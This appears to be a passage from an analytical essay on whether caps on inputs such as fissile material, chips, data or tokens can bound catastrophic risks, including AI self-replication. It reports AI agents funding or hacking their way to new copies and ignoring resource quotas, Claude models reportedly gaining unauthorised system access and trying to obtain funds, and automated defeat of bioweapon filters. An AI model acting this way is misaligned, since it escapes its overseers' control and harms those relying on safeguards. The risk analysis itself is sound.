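Nuclear weapons come closest to passing all four tests. A bomb needs *fissile material*, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction and is hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert this material from civilian plants. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) sets a *significant quantity* for each material, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies lists the values in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*.

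| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

These amounts allow for manufacturing losses and are not the physical minimum for a chain reaction. Skilled designers can build a bomb with less material, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody has found such a minimum for the computation needed to train a dangerous AI model.

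To check for missing material, inspectors compare a plant's books with what it physically holds:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurements, a nonzero balance would mean a loss or a mistake in the books. But real measurements have errors, which in a large plant can exceed a bomb's worth of material. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of years, a theft of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm only to about 6%. A thief would have to take about 263 kg for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting the theft.

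Monthly balances with the same percentage error reduce the standard error to about 7 kg and raise the chance of catching a theft of 8 kg in a single month to about 33%. But a thief who takes two-thirds of a kilogram every month is still almost undetectable in any one balance. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can reveal that somebody has opened a container even if nobody weighs its contents.

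Fissile material accounts are less precise than a type-checked software budget, which can be exact to the last cent, but they track something a nuclear bomb can't be made without. A software budget may count something that isn't necessary for the harm. Fissile material accounts still have gaps. International inspectors don't count the military stocks of nuclear-armed states, and two countries that each hid 5 kg of plutonium could pool it and pass the 8 kg threshold.

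### AI that copies itself across machines

An AI system that could copy itself to other computers would be hard to shut down, and many copies could do more damage than one. Each copy needs chips with enough memory to hold the model's weights. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100 chips, which usually means renting 16. At an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, that costs 768 dollars a day. An agent limited to spending 500 dollars a day couldn't keep one extra copy running.

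The allowance no longer limits copying if the copies earn money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that saves its income until it exceeds a "replication budget" and then uses cryptocurrency to pay for another copy. Suppose each copy earns 100 dollars a day more than its rent, and setting up a new one costs 4,000 dollars. The number of copies then doubles every 40 days, so one copy becomes 512 in 360 days. The original owner's budget does not cover these copies unless all their income and spending pass through the same ledger. As with agents that authorise other agents, continued growth depends on whether each copy produces more than one further copy on average.

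Parts of autonomous self-replication already work in tests. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents its own servers with Bitcoin, tested on a replica of the payment network and the server market. Those servers only distribute files, which is much cheaper than running a large AI model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether AI agents copy themselves when an automatic process keeps shutting down their services. It lists ignoring resource quotas as a danger, so a quota that exists only in an agent's instructions can't serve as a cap.

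*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, finds conflicting evidence on whether AI systems can copy themselves. Of the two studies it examines, one weakly supports the ability and the other weakly counts against it. Neither showed an AI system copying itself for long without human help while also having to obtain resources and avoid detection, and the review calls the remaining gap "substantial".

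Stolen computers are a bigger problem for a budget than cheap rented ones. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) studies agents that copy themselves by breaking into other machines, which requires no rent and leaves no rental record. It forecasts that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents. Compression and better training also reduce the number of chips needed for the same ability. A cap on rented chips would slow the spread of large models and limit the number of copies, but it would do little about a small model running on machines it has hacked.

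### Large cyberattacks

Cyberattacks have no known minimum requirement for any countable input. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world from a Ukrainian accounting program and did about 10 billion dollars of damage, by the White House's estimate. That is a tenth of the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. NotPetya spread by itself, so its makers did not have to spend more for it to damage more machines.

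A cap on a rate, such as an hourly limit on deletions, helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Suppose an AI agent broke into a public health insurer's data portal, and a limit allowed it to copy 1,000 records a day. If nobody acted for 90 days, it could take 90,000 records.

A budget also limits a model only if the model cannot get around the barrier that enforces it. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because another company had misconfigured a test environment. Even a perfect count of requests at the intended exit would have missed everything that left by another route. In a letter about the incidents, the office of Representative Greg Casar asked how one of the models had "attempted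 to obtain funds" and how close it had come to succeeding. If a model did obtain money, its owner's spending cap would no longer limit what it could buy.

Attackers' own labour used to limit the scale of their operations. AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations described in a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group had a system that automatically rebuilt its tools whenever security software detected them. A company can still cap how many machines its own agent may contact, which would limit the size of an accident, but attackers who run their own models would face no such cap.

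### Biological weapons

A disease that spreads from person to person can do harm far out of proportion to the amount released. If each infected person infects more than one other on average, the outbreak can keep growing after the release has stopped. A cap on the starting quantity therefore can't bound the harm the way a cap on plutonium can.

The scarce inputs for a chemical or biological weapon are specialised skill, suitable materials and time, and AI could directly make the skill less scarce. Anthropic says its most capable models can significantly help people with only basic technical backgrounds to make such weapons, and it protects those models with extra safeguards. A token budget would be a poor safeguard because the length of an answer has little to do with how much its expert knowledge helps a novice.

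The effort needed to get past a model's safeguards is also falling. Anthropic built an automated system to search for weaknesses in the filters that block biological-weapons requests, and compared it with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of filters. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the people took weeks to months. Anthropic can use the system to repair the filters, but defenders can't count on skilled attackers being slow.

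Controls on materials could still cause delay. But a supplier that checks what a customer wants to buy is applying a permission rule rather than a budget, because it has to ask what the material is for. A limit on the total quantity doesn't take that purpose into account.

### Loss of control

There is no agreed measure for loss of control over a capable AI system, so nobody can say how much of any resource it requires. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki explain the risk from an autonomous system by a combination of properties such as capability, autonomy and access. They write the combination with plus signs but say these do not mean "numerical addition". They also define a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, but note that neither has a unit of measurement.

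Computation is the easiest input to count, but a cap on it fails the know-how test, so it only delays the risk. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that a capability-based threshold may make more sense over time.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic based the change on how the models had behaved, which no record of their computation would have shown.

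### Harms that build up slowly

Some AI risks come from years of ordinary use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the assistant keeps confirming the same story and learns which explanations the user accepts. The user gradually finds it harder to consider alternatives.

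Adding up a small dose from each conversation does not capture this harm, because the effect depends on order. Five replies that challenge the user's view followed by five that confirm it may leave the user in a different state from the same ten replies in reverse. Both sequences add the same amount to the daily total, so a cap on that total has to be set for the worst possible order, and nobody knows what that order is.

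The effects also vary from person to person. Li and colleagues cite research on teenagers in which social media use was linked to better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest, as well as a study in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. A time limit would therefore protect some users but take away something useful from others. Li and colleagues present their example as a scenario to investigate, and the social media evidence doesn't show that AI assistants have the same effects.

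### What a cap would buy

| Risk | Scarce input | Known minimum? | Metered? | What a cap would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Outgoing data | Roughly, but compression lowers it | On the company's network, but not on a stolen drive | Delay; prevention if the total stays below the compressed size |
| Copying by imitation | The model's answers | No | By account, and buyers can use many accounts | Delay and a less complete copy |
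| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material | Yes, approximately | In inspected plants, with measurement errors | Prevention where the accounting is good enough, otherwise delay |
| Self-copying AI | Chips with enough memory | For a given model, but models can shrink | Partly for rented chips, not for hacked ones | Delay and fewer copies |
| Large cyberattacks | Skill and unknown software flaws | No | No | Smaller accidents by a company's own agents; nothing against other attackers |
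| Biological weapons | Skill, materials and time | No useful one | Some materials | Nothing from a token budget; some delay from controls on materials |
| Loss of control | Computation | No | Possible for large clusters | Delay |
| Slow social harms | Time spent with AI | No, and order matters | Within one service | Smaller harm for some users, nothing for others |

Only two of the eight rows list prevention, and in both the input is a physical quantity or a number of bytes that the harm requires. Both also need safeguards other than a budget, such as cameras in nuclear plants and checks on insiders at AI companies.

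### Is delay worth having?

Supporters of caps can accept this table and still want caps, because a modest delay makes a large difference when harm grows by doubling. A malicious program that doubles its copies every day reaches 512 copies in the nine days defenders need to release a fix. If a limit on connections slows the doubling to once every three days, the program reaches only eight. For model weights compressed 16-fold, a tenfold lower limit on outgoing data cut a thief's chance of success from 88% to 28%.

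A cap needs to block only one of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a local failure could become catastrophic by spreading, escaping intervention and then making recovery impossible. Blocking one of these steps reduces the risk from that route, though other routes may remain. The work of installing a cap can also be useful. Anthropic says that limiting outgoing data required it to learn how data left its systems, which made it better at detecting and responding to attacks.

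Critics reply that a proved bound on the wrong quantity can make people feel safer than they are. Li and colleagues argue that an organisation creates a blind spot when it treats easily counted quantities as a complete account of safety. Their position paper doesn't measure how often this happens, but Anthropic has seen something similar with another safeguard, in which employees approve certain commands from its coding agent. Anthropic found that this review seems weak even against simple disguises, probably because employees almost never see anything malicious and so stop being careful.

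A budget could also give people false reassurance, since it too will show no problem on nearly every day. The risk is smaller if whoever sets the cap says exactly what it limits, for example that at most 1 GB a day can leave a certain network, and doesn't call the model secure. The supporters' case also depends on avoiding false reassurance. A cap that stretches a theft from six days to 63 helps only if somebody is watching the traffic during those 63 days, and people who believe the cap has already prevented the theft have little reason to watch.
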